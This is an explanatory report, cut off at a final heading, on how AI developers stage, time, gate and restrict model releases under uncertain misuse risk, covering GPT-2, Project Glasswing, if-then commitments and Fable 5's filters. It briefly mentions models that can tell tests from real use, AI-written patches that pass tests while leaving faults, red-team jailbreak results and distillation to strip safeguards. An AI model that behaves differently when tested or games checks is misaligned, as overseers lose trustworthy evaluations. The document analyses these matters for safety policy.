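# Conditional release commitments for AI models when misuse risk is uncertain

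## What is a conditional release commitment?

A conditional release commitment is a public promise to release an AI model, widen access to it, or hold it back, depending on stated evidence or a stated date. AI companies make these promises because a capable model may help some users do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or producing a biological weapon, and nobody can measure in advance how much it will help them. Most of these promises are voluntary.

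Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, made a conditional release commitment in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that Anthropic had paused "the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of the standard it thinks more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable of their day, and misuse classifiers are separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for signs of harmful use.

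A conditional release commitment has five elements: the model it covers, the evidence or date that triggers action, the action promised, the person or body that decides, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. Amodei's promise covers new frontier models without naming any. The trigger is evidence of better classifiers, but the quoted passage gives no number or test for "better", so an outsider could not check whether the condition has been met. The promised action is general release, which means any ordinary customer can use the model. Giving a few chosen customers earlier access would not break the promise.

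Anthropic itself decides when the pause ends. It has given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, "employee-like access" to its models, but the passage gives them no say over the pause. Amodei did not write what happens if the evidence is unclear. The word "until" suggests that the pause continues, which is a cautious default, but a company that sets its own standard can also declare the doubt resolved whenever it likes. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, suggested a more definite rule for doubtful cases, which is to keep the model behind a secure, closely monitored interface for a sustained period and see how a given group uses it.

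The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks. CyberScoop reported that the six weeks applied to the model's release, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, both report that they apply to training. A training delay does not determine who may use the model afterwards. Anthropic wants the time to secure the new model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy and run) and to improve its alignment (roughly, how well it follows human intentions and values). For this delay, Amodei did set a date and a rule for doubt. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

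### From internal use to open weights

Developers can release a model to varying degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, drawing on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the company get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Everything; only its own staff can study the model |
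| Gradual or staged | More of the system over a set period | Watch for misuse and study harms between steps |
| Hosted | Typed requests and answers, through the developer's own website or app | Filter requests and withdraw access |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the customer's own software, sometimes with the option of further training | Track users, cap their usage and withdraw access |
| Downloadable | The model's weights | Very little; users can weaken or remove the safety controls |
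| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | Very little |

Staged release is an odd item in this list because it describes movement along the range, not a position on it. Solaiman also treats vetting as a separate choice, because a developer can admit only approved users at the hosted, API or downloadable level. Vetting works better where the developer runs the model and can revoke access, because an approved user of a downloadable model can send the weights to someone else. A model can also move along the range without its developer choosing to move it. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

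Releasing a system more openly lets more outsiders audit and study it, but makes misuse harder to control. Restricting access concentrates knowledge and power in the few companies that can afford to build such systems. Even keeping a model fully closed carries some risk, because employees use unreleased models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

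Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separated release from access. Release determines whether a component, such as the weights, is available at all. Access depends on the computing power and money needed to use that component, its technical usability, and how well the system serves the user's purpose. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at reduced precision took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. The smallest models derived from DeepSeek's R1, which was also downloadable, ran on a personal computer. A good chat interface can make a closed model usable by a malicious person with few computer skills.

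A company can keep the literal terms of a promise about release while still widening access, by cutting the price, making the interface easier to use or adding an option to retrain the model. Kembery and Reed propose a grid to address this problem. Its rows are groups of users, from governments and trusted auditors to researchers and the public, and its columns are types of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. The company would make a separate decision for each cell, based on evidence.

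### The four forms

In staged access, a developer releases a model in steps, to larger groups of users or in larger sizes, and pauses between steps to observe the effects. The developer hopes to learn from a small release what it could not learn from tests alone, or to give some users a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company held its Mythos model back for four months.

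A timed release happens on a fixed date or after a fixed delay, whatever the developer learns in the meantime. Anyone can check whether the developer kept its commitment, but the model is due for release even if its safeguards aren't ready.

Under structured access, people can use a model only through an interface that its developer controls, so the developer can monitor, limit or end their use. This arrangement may last for the whole life of the model. It is a conditional commitment only if the developer also announces what would lead it to grant or withdraw access.

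Evaluation-gated release depends on the results of specified tests of the model and its safeguards. If the results are bad enough, the developer doesn't release the model. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) extended the idea to multiple companies. A developer whose model fails would pause and notify its competitors, which would pause related work too. All of them would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

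Companies combine these forms. A developer might open an interface to a hundred vetted firms, wait at least three months, and then widen access only if tests of its filters go well.

### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

Evaluation-gated release usually rests on an "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The general form is that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will, if necessary, delay deployment or even development until they are.

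Karnofsky gave a detailed example. The "if", which he called a tripwire, is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictured someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and must store it so that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

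The commitment needs a separate clause for the weights because anyone who has them can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Practical tests are mostly easier than the real task, so they are best at showing that a model is still far from the tripwire. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, which would require the safeguards once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near.

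Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who expect none for decades can sign the same commitment. The second group can accept it because they expect it to require little more than some testing. One objection is that careful companies would bind themselves and fall behind careless ones. Karnofsky's partial answer was an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. He did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run, and thought regulation would have to follow. He also considered the method a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

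Companies set out such commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. It uses the term "capability threshold" for what Karnofsky called a tripwire, a described level of dangerous ability at which the company says stronger safeguards become necessary. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who the customers are, and monitoring what they do.

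The frameworks in force when Karnofsky wrote differed in how strictly the "if" determined the "then". OpenAI's rated risks as low, medium, high or critical and allowed deployment only if the rating after mitigation was medium or below. Anthropic's defined "AI safety levels", modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and committed the company to pause deployment and development if its safeguards lagged, a condition it has since loosened. Google DeepMind's described dangerous capabilities and possible mitigations, but let the company decide case by case which mitigations to apply to which capabilities. This is much the weakest commitment of the three, because the company chooses its response after seeing the result. Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), written by independent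 experts, reports that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed.

### Why misuse risk is uncertain

A capability threshold describes only the model. The harm from a release also depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet, and a developer is unsure of all three.

To settle how much a model's abilities would help novices make and release a weapon, developers would have to give some novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to try, and compare them with novices who have no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use safer and quicker substitutes. A model that fails one of these tests may succeed with different prompts, extra training or better tools, and a model that passes may only have memorised similar problems. The tests can also mislead because some models can distinguish them from real use.

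Developers can't find out who would misuse a model by testing it, because that depends on people. Karnofsky reasoned that few people have the expertise to build a weapon, and far fewer of them want to. A model that supplies the expertise removes one barrier, so the danger depends on how many people want to build a weapon and lack only the expertise. Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. The same model might give a novice a great deal of uplift and a government laboratory almost none. Kembery and Reed expected that it would be a significant challenge to model different malicious actors with different resources over different periods, and they advised companies against making definitive statements based on sparse evidence.

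It is also uncertain how well safeguards and defenders would cope. When Karnofsky wrote, users could get around models' restrictions with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and nobody knew when developers would solve the problem. Safeguards can also fail because they aren't running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that the company had downgraded its own earlier assessment. Testing how well the filters recognised dangerous requests would not have exposed that gap. Defences outside the company matter too. For example, tight controls on DNA synthesis might prevent even someone with expert advice from obtaining a weapon.

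These uncertainties multiply. As a rough simplification, the expected harm is the number of people who would try, times the increase in each one's chance of success (the uplift), times the share of attempts that get past safeguards and defenders, times the damage done by a success. If a developer knows each of the first three only to within a factor of ten, its estimate spans a factor of a thousand, even without counting uncertainty about the damage. Better tests of the model would reduce the uncertainty about uplift, but most of the other uncertainty would remain.

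### Releasing too early and withholding too long

A company that decides under this much uncertainty could release a model that turns out to enable serious harm, or hold back one that would have done far more good than damage. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may expose citizens to harm if they act slowly or design bad measures if they act without technical understanding.

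The harm from releasing a model too early falls largely on people who had no part in the decision, such as the owners of hacked systems or the victims of an attack. The developer may lose trust and perhaps face lawsuits, but it also collects the revenue from the launch. Kembery and Reed point out that wider access can bring in more paying customers even while it strengthens malicious users. How long the error lasts depends on the form of release. A company can stop further use by closing an interface, though this doesn't reverse harm already done. If it has released the weights and they have spread, it cannot recall them. Harms are also often hard for victims to trace to a particular model.

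Withholding a model too long costs the developer sales, and Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly. Nolan reports that the company's shares nevertheless rose roughly 7 percent at the opening after the essay appeared, but one morning's trading after a long and varied announcement is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delays. Withholding also affects people outside the company. Kembery and Reed list delays to safety research that requires access to the model, useful applications that nobody builds, and a more unequal distribution of power over advanced AI. Security teams also lose the chance to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Most of these people will never know what they missed, so they are less likely to complain than the victims of an attack.

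## What do staged access and timed release buy?

A developer that fears both errors can release part of what it has and watch what happens before deciding about the rest. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The release was the first full case of staged access, and OpenAI published a long account of what it learned between the stages.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

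OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (weights). It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI put the weights online for download at each stage, so after each release it could only postpone the next.

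*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. Its staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Four outside institutions also studied the model, under legal agreements or through a secure interface to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output, and the University of Oregon examined its biases.

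The monitoring found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone had built anything. Those people understood little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. This was evidence about amateurs, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, though they thought those groups were the most likely to have the means and the motive.

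At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article and picked the best three or four of every 20 attempts to show readers. Readers found the 355-million version's articles credible about 66 percent of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75 percent, which was statistically similar to the real article. When they automated the selection, the last increase in size made less difference than the one before it. This suggested that releasing the largest version would add relatively little risk of credible fake news.

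The detection results were mixed. A simple classifier distinguished the smallest version's writing from human writing with 88 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 74 percent for the largest version. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. OpenAI later built a detector that was about 95 percent accurate on the largest version. But detectors trained on smaller versions did worse on larger ones, so a defence that works at one stage may fail at the next. The Middlebury group retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The retrained models produced ideologically consistent text, and an existing detector missed most of it.

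OpenAI could have run the Cornell study without releasing anything, by giving the researchers private access. The public stages made it possible to see whether anyone abused the smaller versions, and they let researchers with no OpenAI agreement do their own work. One such group trained the smallest version to write convincing fake Yelp and Amazon reviews, and found that a detector could spot the Amazon ones with 97 percent accuracy. OpenAI wrote that examples of real misuse would affect the timing of its releases, but it set no numerical threshold, so it is hard to say what finding would have stopped the November release.

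Some researchers thought that withholding large models weakened defences against misuse. Rowan Zellers and colleagues found that their fake-news generator, GROVER, could detect text from its own family of models with 92 percent accuracy, and argued for releasing large generators so that defenders could use them. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, since its best detector used a different kind of model that does not generate text. Students at Brown University objected on practical grounds, and in August 2019 published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. Their release cut the effective delay from nine months to about six. A student in Munich had also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could reproduce the model whatever OpenAI did.

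A leak can cut a stage short. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked after 12 days, which was too soon for studies like those at Cornell or Middlebury. OpenAI had seen the same danger in its own partnerships, because each extra partner made a hack or a leak more likely. A developer that plans a stage of several months is therefore, in effect, promising to keep the weights secure for that long.

### Project Glasswing

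Developers can also give everyone the same model but start with a small group of users. According to Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system or disrupt it. Anthropic gave the model to organisations responsible for widely used software so that they could find and fix flaws in that software before attackers had a model with similar abilities.

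The first group had about 50 members. Eleven were launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and the rest built or maintained other critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. At first, participants had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened this rule in May to let partners share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

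In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

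The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

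Outsiders can't check the total of 10,000, because security teams normally keep the details of a flaw secret until users have had time to install a fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to being asked to trust the company, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. There is better evidence on Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent deserved the rating. The partners' total may shrink similarly if it is based on the model's own ratings.

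### What a quiet stage proves

The early stages of GPT-2's release made a weaker model available to everyone, including people who wanted to abuse it. Glasswing instead gave the full model to a few organisations that had every reason not to misuse it. A few months without incident among such users is reassuring but rules out little, as a short calculation shows.

Let *p* be the share of users who would misuse the model. If users act independently, the chance that none of *n* users misuses it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no misuse is observed, the usual 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the bound is close to 3/*n*.

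Suppose Anthropic watched 200 partners and saw no misuse. The upper bound on the misuse rate would be 3/200, or 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent for the original 50 partners. If the model then went to a million people and 1.5 percent of them misused it, that would be 15,000 people. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the developer would need to see no misuse among about 30,000 users, and even that rate would mean 100 misusers in a million.

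This bound is also optimistic, because it assumes that the developer notices every case of misuse. If monitoring catches only half of the misusers, the bound for 200 partners doubles to 3 percent. The bound also applies only to people like those in the sample. The good behaviour of Apple's security team is almost no evidence about a stranger who signs up with a stolen credit card, so no number of additional vetted partners could establish how often such strangers would misuse the model.

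Problems during a stage are much more informative than their absence. A single case of misuse by a partner, or a single leak, would show that the vetting had failed. Limited access can also expose practical problems, as it did in Glasswing. Within weeks, Anthropic had learned that the slow part of the work was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

One argument for skipping stages is that most new models are only slightly more capable than those already available, so there is rarely a large jump to smooth out. Another is that a stage adds little if a company already tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaves enough margin for what its tests miss, makes its model hard to jailbreak and monitors use well. On this view, staging mostly protects against a company doing these other things badly.

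The reply is that the argument's conditions did not hold for hacking in 2026, because Mythos Preview was a large jump in ability. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a hacking test on which it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, quotes an even wider gap from Anthropic's own tests. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified in this case. At least for building attacks, these test results are hard to reconcile with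 Schneier's view that the model was nothing special.

The other safeguards were not good enough either. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Even perfect safeguards on Mythos would not have protected anyone from a rival's model that lacked them. Staged access can help with that problem by giving defenders time to prepare.

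### Timed release and the head start

That time is the head start, the period in which defenders have a capability and attackers do not. Security researchers have long used fixed deadlines to give defenders a head start on individual flaws. Under its *90+30 policy*, Google's Project Zero team privately tells a software vendor about a flaw and gives it 90 days to issue a fix, known as a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. For example, if the vendor issues a patch on day 47, the team publishes on day 77.

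If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, so a vendor cannot delay publication by working slowly. A vendor that is nearly done can ask for 14 more days, and the limit drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

An AI company could make the same kind of promise by announcing that a model will go on general release six months after defenders receive it. The comparison is imperfect because Google's deadline puts pressure on the vendor, which is the one able to fix the flaw, while a model release deadline puts pressure on thousands of organisations at once, most of which made no agreement with the developer. Releasing a model also gives attackers a way to look for more flaws, rather than revealing a single one. For Glasswing, Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days but gave no date for general availability, and its statements about availability later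 changed.

Whether a head start is long enough depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose they fix half of the remaining flaws every six months. After *t* months, the share still open is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/6. A six-month head start leaves half of the flaws open, nine months leaves about 35 percent, and twelve months leaves a quarter. Getting down to 10 percent takes about 20 months. Defenders fix fewer flaws each month, while people without early access keep waiting.

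Attackers may get an equivalent model before the nine months are over, though. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of release decisions, a private window is useful only if defenders finish deploying protections before the public release and before attackers obtain the capability independently. If attackers in the hypothetical case have an even chance of getting an equivalent model within nine months, at a constant rate, the chance that defenders close a given flaw in time falls from 65 percent to about 49 percent.

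*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to estimate how long defenders should have exclusive access to a model before its release. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it estimates that the best window is about 168 days. This lowers the simulated frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, so about four-fifths of the attacks remain. The 168-day figure depends heavily on the inputs. The finding that some window beats immediate release is more robust, and held in 80 to 95 percent of the runs with varied inputs.

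### How quickly the flaws closed

Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, so we can compare the hypothetical rate with a real one. Its dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws by 2 November 2026, of which 629 had been patched by maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after a project's code (Anthropic, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 217, based on the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger also lists 4,866 other flaws reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported.

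The two figures for fixes are compatible. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, and that the ledger marks 217 of these as fixed. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. For the table's earlier dates, the security site Openwall (2026) preserved the dashboard's wording from May, and VulnCheck counted the ledger's entries in September.

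| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Reported, including fixed | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic's dashboard, copied by Openwall | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 8 September | Anthropic's ledger, counted by VulnCheck | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| 2 November | Anthropic's ledger, reported by Poireault | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| 2 November | Anthropic's dashboard | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

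The November shares make the maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were recent. The flaws reported by 22 May are a fairer test. Even if all 629 patches belonged to that batch, maintainers would have closed only 39 percent of it after more than five months, compared with about 46 percent at the hypothetical rate of half every six months. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, which would make the May batch smaller, and it may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But the hypothetical rate was probably optimistic for open-source software.

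Maintainers have not yet started work on most of the flaws. By November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to check the findings. The company now also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the checking to people who were already busy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he went through, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

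AI could also speed up the repairs, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, but the evidence from other models is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. Both models rarely succeeded fully. They often closed only some of the routes to an attack, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, but a patch that only appears to work is worse than a flaw still recorded as unfixed, because people stop looking at it.

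Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla made 271 repairs in one version of Firefox, more than the 217 entries marked "fixed" in the whole ledger. The ledger leaves out what partners fix in their own products, so its count doesn't measure Glasswing as a whole. Customers of Claude Security, a product that uses Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The head start seems to have been most useful to organisations with paid security staff and control over their own code.

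To measure the danger, VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Most of the flaws may never have been much use to an attacker. It is equally possible that attackers did not yet have a model good enough to exploit them, in which case the number was low only because the defenders' head start had not run out.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. That would give defenders roughly 8 to 14 months from the April launch. At the hypothetical rate, 40 percent of the flaws would still be open after 8 months and 20 percent after 14, and the open-source projects appear to be patching more slowly than that. A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*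 will shorten maintainers' deadlines from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports from January 2027. That is sensible if attackers will soon find the same flaws themselves, but it gives people who are already behind less time to catch up.

### Who is left out of the early circle

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced security tools. Even if only 200,000 need it, two hundred partners are just 0.1 percent of them. Lacking access matters less for some than for others. Firefox users get Mozilla's fixes by installing an update. A hospital that runs custom software gets no such help, and a bank without access may spend months with flaws that a competitor with access has already found.

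Open-source maintainers are in an awkward position because they receive reports of flaws whether or not they have the model. The Linux Foundation, itself a partner, argued in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that access to the best security tools should not go only to "the few with the cash and the headcount". Anthropic let maintainers apply for access and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Money and access help maintainers find flaws, but they mostly lack the time to fix them, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

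Public authorities also got access late. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the programme excluded most financial supervisors, who had privately pressed for its findings to be shared more widely. Techzine reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency gained access with the June expansion. Independent researchers could use only public models, which is one reason disputes over how good Mythos was and how much it found have been so hard to settle.

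Anthropic chose the members of both groups. In October it moved them into an expanded verification programme, which security teams can apply to join and which has three levels of access. This helps organisations that the earlier lists missed. But every new group of users gives an attacker another chance to get access, by lying during vetting or stealing a partner's account, and the head start ends for everyone once one attacker succeeds.

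## How does access through a controlled interface limit misuse?

Staged access and timed release delay public use of a model. Structured access is meant to make public use less dangerous by never giving users a copy of the model.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for controlled access on the grounds that an AI model is both information and a tool. Anyone who has the model file can copy, alter and share it, but people can also use the model without having the file, through an interface that allows some uses and blocks others. Developers worried about misuse had mostly been asking what information to publish. Shevlane thought this question had no good answer for a dual-use technology (one with both helpful and harmful applications), because people who know enough to use it well also know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone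 to offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

Shevlane's alternative was to keep the model on the developer's servers and apply two kinds of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove its safety features, or from building their own version without them. A developer can attempt both kinds of controls with downloadable software, but they work much better on the developer's own servers, where the developer can also change the rules later and withdraw a single ability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI banned some uses, such as spam, allowed others freely,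 and judged the rest case by case.

Customers can still copy some of a model's abilities through an interface by collecting its answers in bulk and training a new model on them, a technique known as distillation. The new model needn't have any of the original's safeguards. Shevlane suggested quotas as a defence. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, distillers now often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts.

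### The layers in use now

Companies combine several controls because each of them fails sometimes.

| Layer | Misuse it addresses | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Strangers with no legitimate need, and thieves using someone else's account | Paperwork, delay, and exclusion of people who can't prove who they are or what they do |
| Trained refusals | Openly harmful requests | Refusals of defensive or scientific work that resembles an attack |
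| Filters on requests and answers | Disguised requests, and answers the model should not have given | Blocked or weaker answers to harmless questions |
| Account monitoring | Attacks spread over many requests or accounts | The company keeps their data and may read it |
| Withdrawal of access | Known misusers, and newly discovered weaknesses | Interrupted work, sometimes for customers who did nothing wrong |

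A model usually can't distinguish a program's owner from a thief when either asks it to find flaws in the program. Checking customers before granting access helps, but it doesn't stop an approved employee who later turns to crime. Monitoring might catch that employee, but often only after the misuse has happened, so filters have to prevent most of the harm.

Ordinary users also notice filters more than any other layer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. These requests form a "safety margin", so an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only them and not the dangerous material beyond. A wider margin gives more protection but blocks more ordinary work.

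### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same model. A spokesperson told Semafor that the difference between them "is not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow".

Anyone could use Fable 5. When its filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, they sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and notified the user. Anthropic considered this a far better experience than a refusal. A user whose request is flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so it is more acceptable to set the filters with a wide safety margin. Rerouting protects the public only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacked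 the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

Anthropic gave the partners in Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity restrictions lifted. It can lift restrictions separately for each subject, and it planned to offer selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on.

### What the safeguards stopped, and what they blocked by mistake

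At launch, Anthropic reported that outsiders it paid to attack Fable 5's safeguards had found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours. A testing partner also sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and Anthropic thought nobody could rule one out.

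A thousand hours is also a short test. By the same reasoning that gave the upper bound for Glasswing's partners, making no discoveries in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred skilled attackers working 40 hours each would make about 12 discoveries in the first week. The true rate may be far lower, but establishing that would take much more testing.

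Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions but did not report what share of those interventions blocked harmless work. That share was probably very high. For example, if one session in 10,000 is malicious and the filters catch every one, intervening in 5 percent of a million sessions would interrupt 100 malicious sessions and 49,900 harmless ones.

Biologists fared worst. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. By August a retrained filter had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Most of the gain went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology,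 toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use Fable 5 for their research.

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and told users of its coding tool to expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The reduction came partly from a rule change that let the public model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The ability to find vulnerabilities was part of the reason Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. Customers had been complaining about the interventions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports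 that the safeguards on Astra, a model OpenAI released later in the year, could also mistakenly stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

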